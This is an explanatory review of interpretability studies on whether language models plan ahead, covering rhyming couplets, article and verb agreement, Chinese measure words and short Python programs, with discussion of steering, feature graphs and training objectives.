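After a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". *What's the plan?* tests whether the words before "trick" lead to the rhyme by deleting both "trick" and the first line, so that nothing in the text calls for a rhyme. The model then completes "And stood for years, enduring every". If lines like this often end in a word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words must favour that rhyme.

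The researchers ran this regeneration test on 1,000 couplets per rhyme family. Some of the new words would belong to the right family by luck, so the researchers estimated chance from how often the new words belonged to the other families. Every model scored above chance.

They then tested lines that the models had written under steering, this time counting words from the new rhyme family. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", steering towards "-ight" produced "Soaring above bathed in golden light". Steered lines led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. In Gemma-3-27B, the two rates were also similar for individual rhyme families.

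However, a line can favour a rhyme for other reasons, such as its subject. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may well end in "light" even if the model ignores the rhyme. The chance level doesn't correct for this. The steered lines are better evidence, because they follow a first line written for a different rhyme. The researchers tried to balance the words in the lines they used to compute the steering vector, but it could still carry a topic, since "night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings.

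Late lookup could also produce a score above chance, because the model affects where its line ends. Suppose it writes without regard to the rhyme and reaches two points where the line could end. Without the first line, the probability of an "-ight" word would be 2% at the first point and 20% at the second. A model that looks up the rhyme at both points will usually end the line at the second, where a rhyming word fits better. The regeneration test would then give a score close to 20% instead of the average of 11%, even though the model chose none of the earlier words for the rhyme. Steering would change which rhyme the model looks up, so steered lines would score above chance for the same reason.

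The researchers also ran the regeneration test in their attention-blocking experiment on Gemma-3-27B. Regeneration rates stayed fairly high when they blocked attention to only the first line's last word or only the line break, but were highest when they blocked neither. Blocking both removes the rhyme for the whole second line, so the experiment can't show when the model needs the rhyme. Blocking attention only while the model writes the first few words would be more informative.

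### From "every trick" to "sun and rain"

The "brick" couplet avoids the problem of where the line ends. Steering Gemma-2-9B at the line break made "sun and rain" more likely than "every trick" after "And stood for years, enduring", as the previous section described.

The change in logits means that "every" was about 13 times as likely as "sun" before steering, and "sun" was about 240 times as likely as "every" afterwards. The text up to that point was identical, so the change must have come from the steering at the line break. "Rain" is also a very natural ending after "sun and", so the new words lead up to the new rhyme rather than merely differing from the old ones.

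A model could do this if it looked up the rhyme at "enduring", because it would still have two words in which to prepare for "rain", but not if it looked up the rhyme only just before writing the last word. The example therefore shows backward planning over a short phrase, but not that the rhyme influenced "And stood for years".

In the "wing" couplet, the model chose between "where true joy will sing" and "bathed in golden light" right after "Soaring above". It initially preferred "where" very strongly, by 14.5 logits, but steering reversed the preference. In another couplet, the choice was between "in vain" and "quite sick", so only one word came before the rhyme. The researchers selected these cases from positions around the middle of the line where steering had a large effect, so the cases don't show how often such choices occur.

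### How early the probabilities shift

*What's the plan?* measures this more widely by comparing the model's predictions at every token of the second line, with and without steering. Both runs use the same unsteered couplet, so any difference in the predictions comes from the steering and not from different earlier words.

They record whether the most likely next token changes, and how far the whole distribution moves. For the second measurement they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

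$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ without steering and $q_i$ is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and the researchers count anything above 1 as high. If the unsteered model gave one token a probability of 100%, the divergence would exceed 1 only if steering reduced that probability to below about 37%.

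These two measurements give four scores. Suppose a second line has eight tokens, steering changes the top prediction for the fifth, seventh and eighth, and the divergence is high for the seventh and eighth. The table compares this invented line with one in which steering affects only the last token, as it would if the model looked up the rhyme only when predicting that token.

| Score | Invented line | Only the last token affected |
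|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a different top prediction | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Tokens with high divergence | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Tokens after the first different top prediction | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Tokens after the first high divergence | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The effect can begin very early in the second line. In one couplet, the researchers steered Gemma-3-27B from "-ee" rhymes towards "-ight" rhymes. After the second line's first word, "Now", the top prediction changed from "it" to "all", although the divergence was still below 1. At a later comma, the top prediction also changed, and the divergence was high.

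Larger models and instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests, generally scored higher. The difference between model sizes was much smaller for the two scores that measure how early the effect begins. Among couplets that a model rhymed reliably, how early the effect began had little to do with rhyming success, and in some examples the rhyming word came before the line had reached a natural end.

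Unlike regeneration, these scores show that steering changes the model's predictions before the rhyme, but they don't show that the new words suit the rhyme better. In Jacopin's whole-line experiment on small models, for instance, steering at the line break often changed the first word without changing the rhyme.

Comparisons between models are also difficult because the steering vectors have very different lengths. In a partial replication covering three of the models, *Planning or Improvisation?* found lengths of 4.0 in Llama-3.2-1B and 116.1 in Gemma-2-2B, and the original protocol multiplies every vector by 1.5 regardless of its length. Stronger steering will disturb more predictions whether or not the model is planning, so the ranking of models could partly reflect how strongly each one was steered. Length alone isn't a fair measure of that strength, since residual vectors also differ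 in length between models.

### Swapping one line for another

Hanna and Ameisen tested more directly whether steering produces a line that suits the new rhyme. They had each Qwen-3 model write the second line twice, once normally and once with its rhyme features steered at the end of the first line. They removed the last word from both versions, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and had it complete each one. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should rhyme more often when completing the steered version than the normal one.

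Which line the model received made almost no difference. The larger models did slightly better with the steered line, but Hanna and Ameisen concluded that there was no strong backward planning.

They also switched steering off and counted how often the model returned to the original rhyme. It did so nearly 100% of the time with its original line and nearly 60% of the time with the steered one. The test used only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, and the model always chose its most likely token, so it would write the same word if given the same text again. That makes the 100% close to automatic, so the drop may not mean that the steered line suits the original rhyme less well. The 60% is more informative, because it shows that the steered lines often still had room for the original rhyme.

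Steering changed the earlier words in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, where steered lines departed from the originals sooner than unsteered lines written with random sampling. In the two smallest models, steering changed the words no more than sampling did. The larger models' new lines weren't clearly better preparation for the new rhyme.

This is what late lookup predicts, since a model that gets the rhyme near the end can fit it to either line. But the test could miss some backward planning, because steering is still on when the model completes the line. Suppose, with no rhyme to match, a rhyming word has a 2% probability after the original line and 5% after the steered one. Regeneration would show that the steered line is 2.5 times as likely to lead to the rhyme. If steering multiplied the odds of a rhyming word by 400, the probabilities would be 89% and 95%, and the lines would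 look nearly equal.

The real effect of steering was weaker on average, since it produced the new rhyme in only about 40% of cases even in the larger models. But it may have been strong in some couplets and almost absent in others, particularly because Hanna and Ameisen's method misses some rhyme features. In that case the earlier words would make little difference in either group. Removing the first line and switching off steering would compare the two lines better.

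### How Qwen-3 fetches the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen's feature graphs support late lookup more directly. They built up to 100 graphs per model, each tracing a correct rhyme word back to the features that led to it. One couplet from Qwen-3 14B reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Later in the line, the lookup described in the previous section copies features for the "-ayed" sound from the end of the first line, and these features stay active until the model writes "laid". Features for the end of a line then help the model stop.

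The researchers called a feature near-end, the kind that triggers this lookup, if seven of its ten strongest activations came two to four tokens before a token containing a line break. If the rhyme is a single token, a feature that first activates four tokens before the line break can influence at most two tokens before the rhyme. The mechanism would therefore let the model choose a short phrase to fit the rhyme, such as "in the" before "night", but not a whole line.

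When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the near-end features, some lines rhymed too early and several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These features therefore probably trigger rhymes for as long as they are active. They also tested the features for the end of a line. Strengthening these after the first two tokens made the line stop early, and reversing them after the rhyme made the model continue far beyond it.

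*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* found two more attention heads in Llama 3.2 that attend to the target word in nearly the same way as the phoneme mover head. When the researchers switched off all three, the model couldn't produce a single rhyme, but it could still rhyme if they left any one of them on. This task has no words between the request and the rhyme, so it can't test backward planning.

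A model that looks up a rhyme only near the end of a line has to know when the end is near, and there is separate evidence that language models can track how much text remains. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses requests such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope", and identifies what it terms "countdown" attention heads. Sentences almost always had exactly the right length when the target was below 11 words, and the median error was less than four words at a target of 24. However, these requests specify both the length and the last word, which a model writing a couplet has to choose itself.

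### Steering towards a word in ordinary prose

Some of the graphs for Qwen-3 14B contained more specific features. In a couplet ending "in the night", for example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model reached that word. Such features appeared in a small minority of couplets, often when the rhyme needed a short lead-in.

To see whether these "say X" features could produce the lead-in themselves, Hanna and Ameisen used them to steer models on 100 fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The fragments were 5 to 15 tokens long and gave the models little reason to be planning for any particular word. The researchers set the features to three, five or seven times their original activation, and counted a result as successful if it met three conditions:

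- The text contained the target word.
- It was coherent up to that word.
- The model had adapted the preceding words to suit it.

In one story about a girl called Mia, the model normally wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Steering towards "night" changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". The sentences first differ at "in", two words before "night", so the feature affected the words leading up to "night" as well as "night" itself. Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

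Larger models produced the target word more often and, when the text was coherent, adapted the earlier words more often. But even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. Very strong steering sometimes made a model insert the target word where it didn't fit, or write only that word.

These outputs were hard to judge. The researchers used a Claude model to check coherence. It agreed with human labels in 80% of a sample of 100, and its errors were mostly in accepting incoherent text. They judged adaptation by hand. A coherent sentence containing "night" also needs suitable words before "night", so the second and third conditions partly overlap. The clearest cases are those like Mia's, where the text changes course before the target word and then leads to it.

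The test shows that some features can cause a model to write a whole short phrase. This ability could help a model finish a line of verse well if it looked up the rhyme two or three words before the last one, but not if it did so only as it wrote the last word.

### The carrot couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit. Given only "A tasty treat, a crunchy", a model would probably continue with "snack" or another food, so this line would fail the regeneration test.

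The researchers counted a feature as planning if it promoted a later word and also influenced the words leading to it. They found no such feature at any step before "habit". They then examined the roughly 26,000 feature activations that accounted for most of the prediction of "habit". One group responded to speech sounds such as "/t/", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words.

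Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised, combining the sound and the meaning only when it needed the word. This conclusion fits the text well, but the evidence is a single couplet from a small model. Their autoencoders covered only the MLP outputs and were trained on the base version of the model. The features for speech sounds might also represent a rhyme family in advance, but the study's criteria would exclude them unless they also promoted "habit" itself.

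The result is consistent with the regeneration rates in *What's the plan?* because those rates are averages over many couplets, and a model can score above chance overall while improvising some lines. But the result differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour on the same prompt, where the "rabbit" features at the line break influenced "like" as well as the last word.

### Fitting a rhyme and needing it

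Many lines can end in any of several rhymes without the earlier words being chosen to suit them. After "Hope flickers where the shadows", a model could write "laid", "fall" or "grow". Even when a line like this fits its rhyme well, a model steered towards another rhyme doesn't need to change the opening.

The results of the two main studies may differ partly because their tests measure different things. Regeneration measures whether the finished line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, while the swap measures whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. If most of a line is neutral and only the last few words sometimes lead up to the rhyme, regeneration can give a clear positive result and the swap a weak one.

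The interventions also differed, in that Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features they could identify, not the whole average difference between two groups of lines. Their steered lines may therefore have kept more of the original rhyme, or lacked information that would have helped the model prepare for the new one.

The studies agree more closely about the end of the line. In Gemma-2-9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme usually affect predictions only towards the end, and the near-end features in Qwen-3 have a similar role. In "sun and rain" and "in the night", the model has two words to prepare for the rhyme. The early shift after "Now" in Gemma-3-27B suggests that the rhyme sometimes affects words earlier in the line, but a change in one top prediction doesn't show that "all" leads to an "-ight" rhyme any better than "it" does.

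Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best evidence for backward planning concerns "like", which comes only three words before "rabbit". Steering Gemma-2-9B at the line break changed "where" to "bathed", which also comes three words before "light". The Claude experiment traced the effect to features for a particular word, whereas the Gemma experiment changed the direction for a whole rhyme family.

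## Planning in grammar, short answers and code

Many lines can lead up to the same rhyme, so it is hard to tell whether the words before it prepare for it. English articles are easier to test because the right article depends on a word that isn't in the text yet, and a researcher only has to check one token. A model has to write "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "bookkeeper".

### Three small choices

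Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun takes "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of the 105 "an" cases in which the model writes "an".

A second task needs arithmetic. After "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", the model should write "is", because the answer is "1". Any other answer needs "are". The third task is in Spanish. "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) should continue with "el", because the answer, "pulpo" (octopus), is masculine.

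In each task, one form is more common than the other, and even small models usually get the common form right. The less common form separates the models:

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Recall of "la" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | 0 (always "a") | Fails | Rises with size, but never above 0.6 |
| 4 billion | In between | Just below chance | |
| 8 billion | In between, higher than 4 billion | Perfect | |
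| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Perfect | |

To check whether the small models knew the answer, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article or verb and let the model continue. With the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. With the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they didn't use its result to choose the verb.

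The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models behaved differently when the researchers forced the wrong verb. They often changed the number to agree with the verb, so after "is" they tended to write "1" even when the sum was something else.

### What the planning features do

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features at the last word of the prompt, "is", using the automatic search described earlier, which selects features by the words they promote or the texts that activate them. They found largely the same features as when searching by hand.

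An "accountant" feature is unsurprising there because the prompt describes an accountant. The feature seems to represent the word in any context, not only when the model is about to write it. The test for planning is whether the feature influences the model's choice between "a" and "an".

The researchers tested this by setting a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen correctly, and to five times their usual activation where it had chosen wrongly. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, but almost only in the "an" cases. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm, and multiplying them didn't help.

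The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a" before "therapist" without any information about the noun, but it needs something to make it write "an" before "accountant". So a model can represent both nouns in advance and yet use only "accountant" to choose the article. Only "an accountant" then meets the definition of backward planning, although the text looks equally well planned in both cases.

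Multiplying the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get "an" wrong, so these models evidently have the connection from the noun to the article. They have notably fewer planning features active when they fail than when they succeed, which suggests that they fail at least partly because too few of the features activate. The smallest models have hardly any planning features active, while the 14-billion-parameter model has many even when it fails.

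Setting the features to five times their usual activation is unnatural, and by itself would show only what the models can do. The result of setting them to zero is better evidence that the 14-billion-parameter model normally relies on them.

### Freezing everything except the direct effect

A simpler explanation for these results is that the decoder vector of the "accountant" feature might happen to point towards the unembedding vector for "an". Other features could raise the logits of both "a" and "an" whenever an article is due, and the small direct contribution from "accountant" would be enough to favour "an". No later feature would need to compute which article fits the noun.

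Suppose a researcher changes the feature's activation by $\Delta a$, and later features respond by changing theirs by $\Delta a_k$. If the normalisation scale $s$ stays fixed and attention plays no part, the lead of "an" over "a" changes by

$$\frac{\Delta a\; d \cdot (u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}})}{s} \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\Delta a_k\; d_k \cdot (u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}})}{s}$$

The first term is the direct effect, which direct logit attribution would calculate, and the sum is the effect through later features. Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions with the model's other features frozen, which sets every $\Delta a_k$ to zero and leaves only the direct effect.

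An example with invented numbers shows how the two results can differ. Suppose the logit of "a" is 1 higher than that of "an". At its normal strength, the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" relative to "a" by 0.05 directly and by 0.4 through a later feature that promotes "an". Making the "accountant" feature five times as strong adds four times these amounts, 0.2 and 1.6. "An" then leads by 0.8, and its probability, counting only the two articles, rises from 27% to 69%. If the later feature is frozen at its normal value, only the direct 0.2 is added, so "a" still leads by 0.8 and the probability of "an" reaches only 31%.

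The actual results followed this pattern. With the other features frozen, zeroing the planning features hurt performance less, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore passes through later features. The circuits contain plausible candidates for these later features, which promote "a" or "an" specifically. Looking only at the words that the "accountant" feature promotes would have missed this indirect influence.

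When the researchers steered the models by adding the planning features to fragments of ordinary children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the features promoted articles directly, articles should have appeared more often. The result also suggests that the link from noun to article operates mainly where the sentence already needs an article.

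The importance of ruling out the direct route is debatable. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires only that the representation cause a suitable context, and a direct push towards "an" would do that too. The test matters more for showing that the model has a separate step for choosing the article.

### Is "an accountant" one unit?

Against the idea that the model stores "an accountant" as one unit, Hanna and Ameisen point to "is" before "1", as described earlier.

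The is/are results broadly match the a/an results. Features for "1" activate features that promote "is", and changing them affects the "is" cases but not the "are" cases. The comparison is less clean, though, because the "is" cases have the most planning features and are the only ones any model gets wrong, so there was little to find in the "are" cases. Features for 1, 2 and 3 were also more common than features for larger numbers. The models may represent small numbers differently, or the transcoders may miss the features for larger ones.

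The forced-article test also casts doubt on the single-unit explanation. When given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant". A model that stored "an accountant" only as a unit should rarely write "accountant" after "a".

The Spanish task adds little support. Changing the planning features had almost no effect, mainly because few were active. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 isn't very capable in languages other than English and Chinese, so they also tried Chinese. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun that follows.

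They wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The model switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Freezing the later layers roughly halved the effect, so the direct route matters more here than for "an", possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The half that freezing removed must come through the later layers, even though the transcoders often had no feature for the specific measure word. Ten sentences are too few to support further conclusions.

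### Answers to questions

*What's the plan?* tested the choice between "a" and "an" in short answers, with the same 23 models as in its rhyme experiments. The researchers chose ten pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", in which one noun takes "an" and the other "a". Steering in both directions gives 20 ordered pairs. Each noun had 13 questions for computing a steering vector and five for testing it. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". Every prompt began with two example questions, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane", to show the model that its answer should include an article.

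They steered at a single token near the end of the question and kept whichever layer and position worked best. That position was usually the question's last word, but it was the question mark for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions.

Steering made the target noun more common in the answers, and the article shifted with it in all 23 models. For example, steering from "eye" to "heart" made "an" rarer and "a" more common. Steering had a limited effect on the noun when a question strongly suggested the original answer. Even with steering, the models produced the target noun much less often than they did for questions written to elicit it. The researchers think the models spread their answers over several positions and layers, so changing one of them isn't enough.

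The consistent shift in articles is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Every pair has one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the steering vector may include the difference between the articles. Steering could then change the article first, and the noun would follow because "a eye" is very unlikely. Pairs such as "eye" and "ear", which both take "an", would be a useful control, since steering between them should change the noun but not the article.

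A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B partly deals with this problem. The prompts were questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by "Now there". The researchers steered at the question mark between the answers "3" and "1":

| Steering | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|
| From "1" to "3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| From "3" to "1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

On the question about the keys, steering towards "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

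That is a good control, but the effect may come from very few questions, since each answer had only ten test questions. If the question about the keys was one of them, it alone accounts for almost all of the 9.4%. Steering in the other direction often changed "is" to "are" but never changed the number, which suggests that the vector can change the verb without changing any plan for the answer.

The paper also looked for the attention heads behind these effects in Gemma-2-9B. The two heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to question answering, where a different head in layer 39 seems important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. Models seem to learn a separate way of preparing for a later word in each kind of task.

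### Planning in short programs

Code has firmer constraints than prose, and tests can check whether it works. Nainani and colleagues used MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of 974 short Python tasks, each with a few tests. They analysed the first 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They applied their two criteria: a feature must promote a later token, and subtracting the feature must both remove that token and change the text leading up to it.

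These are the three examples they describe as planning:

| Task | Token the model is about to write | Later token | Earliest feature found | Result of subtracting the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort tuples by their second value | The comma in `sorted(marks,` | "1" in `x[1]` | First layer, at "sorted" | `sorted(marks)`, which sorts by the first value |
| Find the nth tetrahedral number | The opening bracket of the formula | "2" in `(n + 2)` | First layer, at "find" | `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` |
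| Form the largest number from a list of digits | "digits" in `digits.sort()` | "sort" | Layer 17 of 26, at the tab before the code | A loop that returns the largest single digit |

All three changed programs fail the tests, but they are readable code and not the nonsense that strong steering sometimes produces.

The "sort" example is the most convincing. Its feature is active after the model has read the whole task, and it promotes a word that describes what the program should do. Without this feature, the model begins with `max_num = 0` and tries another approach. But only a full stop separates "digits" from "sort", so this example is closer to "an accountant" than to a plan for the whole program.

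The other two examples are weaker because both features are in the first layer, where the list of words that a feature promotes is least reliable. In Gemma 2, such a feature may have a digit at the top of its list because it responds to digits in the text, not because it helps the model write them. A digit such as "1" or "2" is also likely to appear in a program by default, which makes an accidental match more likely.

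The position also matters, because by "sorted" the model has read that it must use the second value and could in principle have chosen the "1", whereas at "find" it hasn't yet read what to find.

In the tetrahedral example, the main text says that the researchers subtracted features for "2", but the appendix lists "1". The "1" is probably a misprint, because the steered program still contains "1" twice and so would fail the requirement that the later token disappear.

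Of the 60 tasks, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no rule for which tasks fell into which group, and the model switched between the two even within one program. The count of 13 could be too high, given the problems with first-layer features, or too low, because the criteria exclude plans that use only indirect effects.

A newer study, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), looks much further ahead but doesn't test causes. The researchers trained linear probes on models that were working through software tasks by reasoning, editing files and running tests. The probes could predict the outcomes of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance, where a step is an action by the agent, not a token. This doesn't mean the agent had planned those edits, since a hard task or a bad start could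 also make later failures predictable.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

The instruction-tuned model scores 100% on both groups because the researchers chose tasks it could solve, so we can learn little from the gap between the two models. The gap between the groups is more informative, because all six of the base model's failures were in the planning group. If the failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, this would have happened only about 1.3% of the time. But the planning tasks may be harder, and the study doesn't control for difficulty.

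The base model's mistakes suggest that it also prepares for later tokens, but sometimes for the wrong ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula `1+2(n-1)`. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. On the largest-number task, it had features for "max" and none for the correct approach. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the model's choice of target and doesn't create the ability to plan. Two examples are weak evidence for this, though the corrected formula is a good result because removing a feature rarely improves a program by accident.

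Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models. The base models were slightly better at "an", but only the instruction-tuned models achieved high recall of "is", even though the base models could do the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen attribute these differences to training data, since descriptions of professions resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

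### Why models might plan in some tasks and not others

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn what that word requires of the text before it, which differs from task to task. A model may learn to do this only after it has used up easier ways to reduce its loss. It would learn the planning needed for "an" early, because the word is very common, but a small model might never learn to plan couplets, which are rare.

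Recall of "an" and "is" rises with model size within the Qwen-3 family, which fits this explanation. But nobody has tested the explanation, which is about the order in which a model learns, and size changes many things at once. Tracking the article circuit across checkpoints saved during training would be a more direct test.

Their second suggestion concerns teacher forcing. As *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains, this is the standard way to train language models: the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, whatever it would have written itself. The loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

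$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model wrongly gives "a" a higher probability than "an" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an" as the next word. The model never has to continue from its own "a", and "accountant" is easy to predict after "an". This could weaken the pressure to plan, but can't remove it, because the one mistake on "an" still adds to the loss.

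*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea by training small transformers on an artificial task. The model must find a path through a star graph, where two paths leave the start and only one reaches the goal. After the first step, each node has one way out, so a model that sees the correct first step can just follow the connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had argued that teacher forcing teaches models this shortcut instead of how to choose the path.

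Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, no matter how much data they had. Models that Huang and colleagues also trained to predict the token after next reached 100% with half a million examples. From the start node, these models had to predict the second step without seeing the first, so the shortcut no longer worked.

The shortcut is only part of the explanation. In a second task, the path branched at every node, which made following the connections useless. Next-token models improved with more data and parameters on this task, but models that predicted several tokens still did better in most settings. When the task was to find values that satisfy a logical formula, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. Huang and colleagues showed that, in a simplified two-layer model, the extra prediction helps because it trains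 the first layer to attend to the goal, so the second layer can work back to the step before the goal.

This is good evidence that the training objective can affect planning, but it comes from small models on artificial problems. Even on such problems, next-token training doesn't always keep models from representing later steps. In the longer path-finding task of *Internal Planning in Language Models*, the hidden states from the prompt contained a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens, even when the models were trained only to predict the next one. Nobody has yet shown that teacher forcing keeps a language model from preparing its rhymes.

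Lastly, Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could increase the pressure to plan. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for the result, so it must continue from its own early mistakes. This suggestion remains untested. The comparisons with instruction-tuned models can't settle it, because instruction tuning also changes the training data. A fair test would train copies of one base model on the same tasks, with and without reinforcement learning, and compare how often each writes "an" when the next word requires it.
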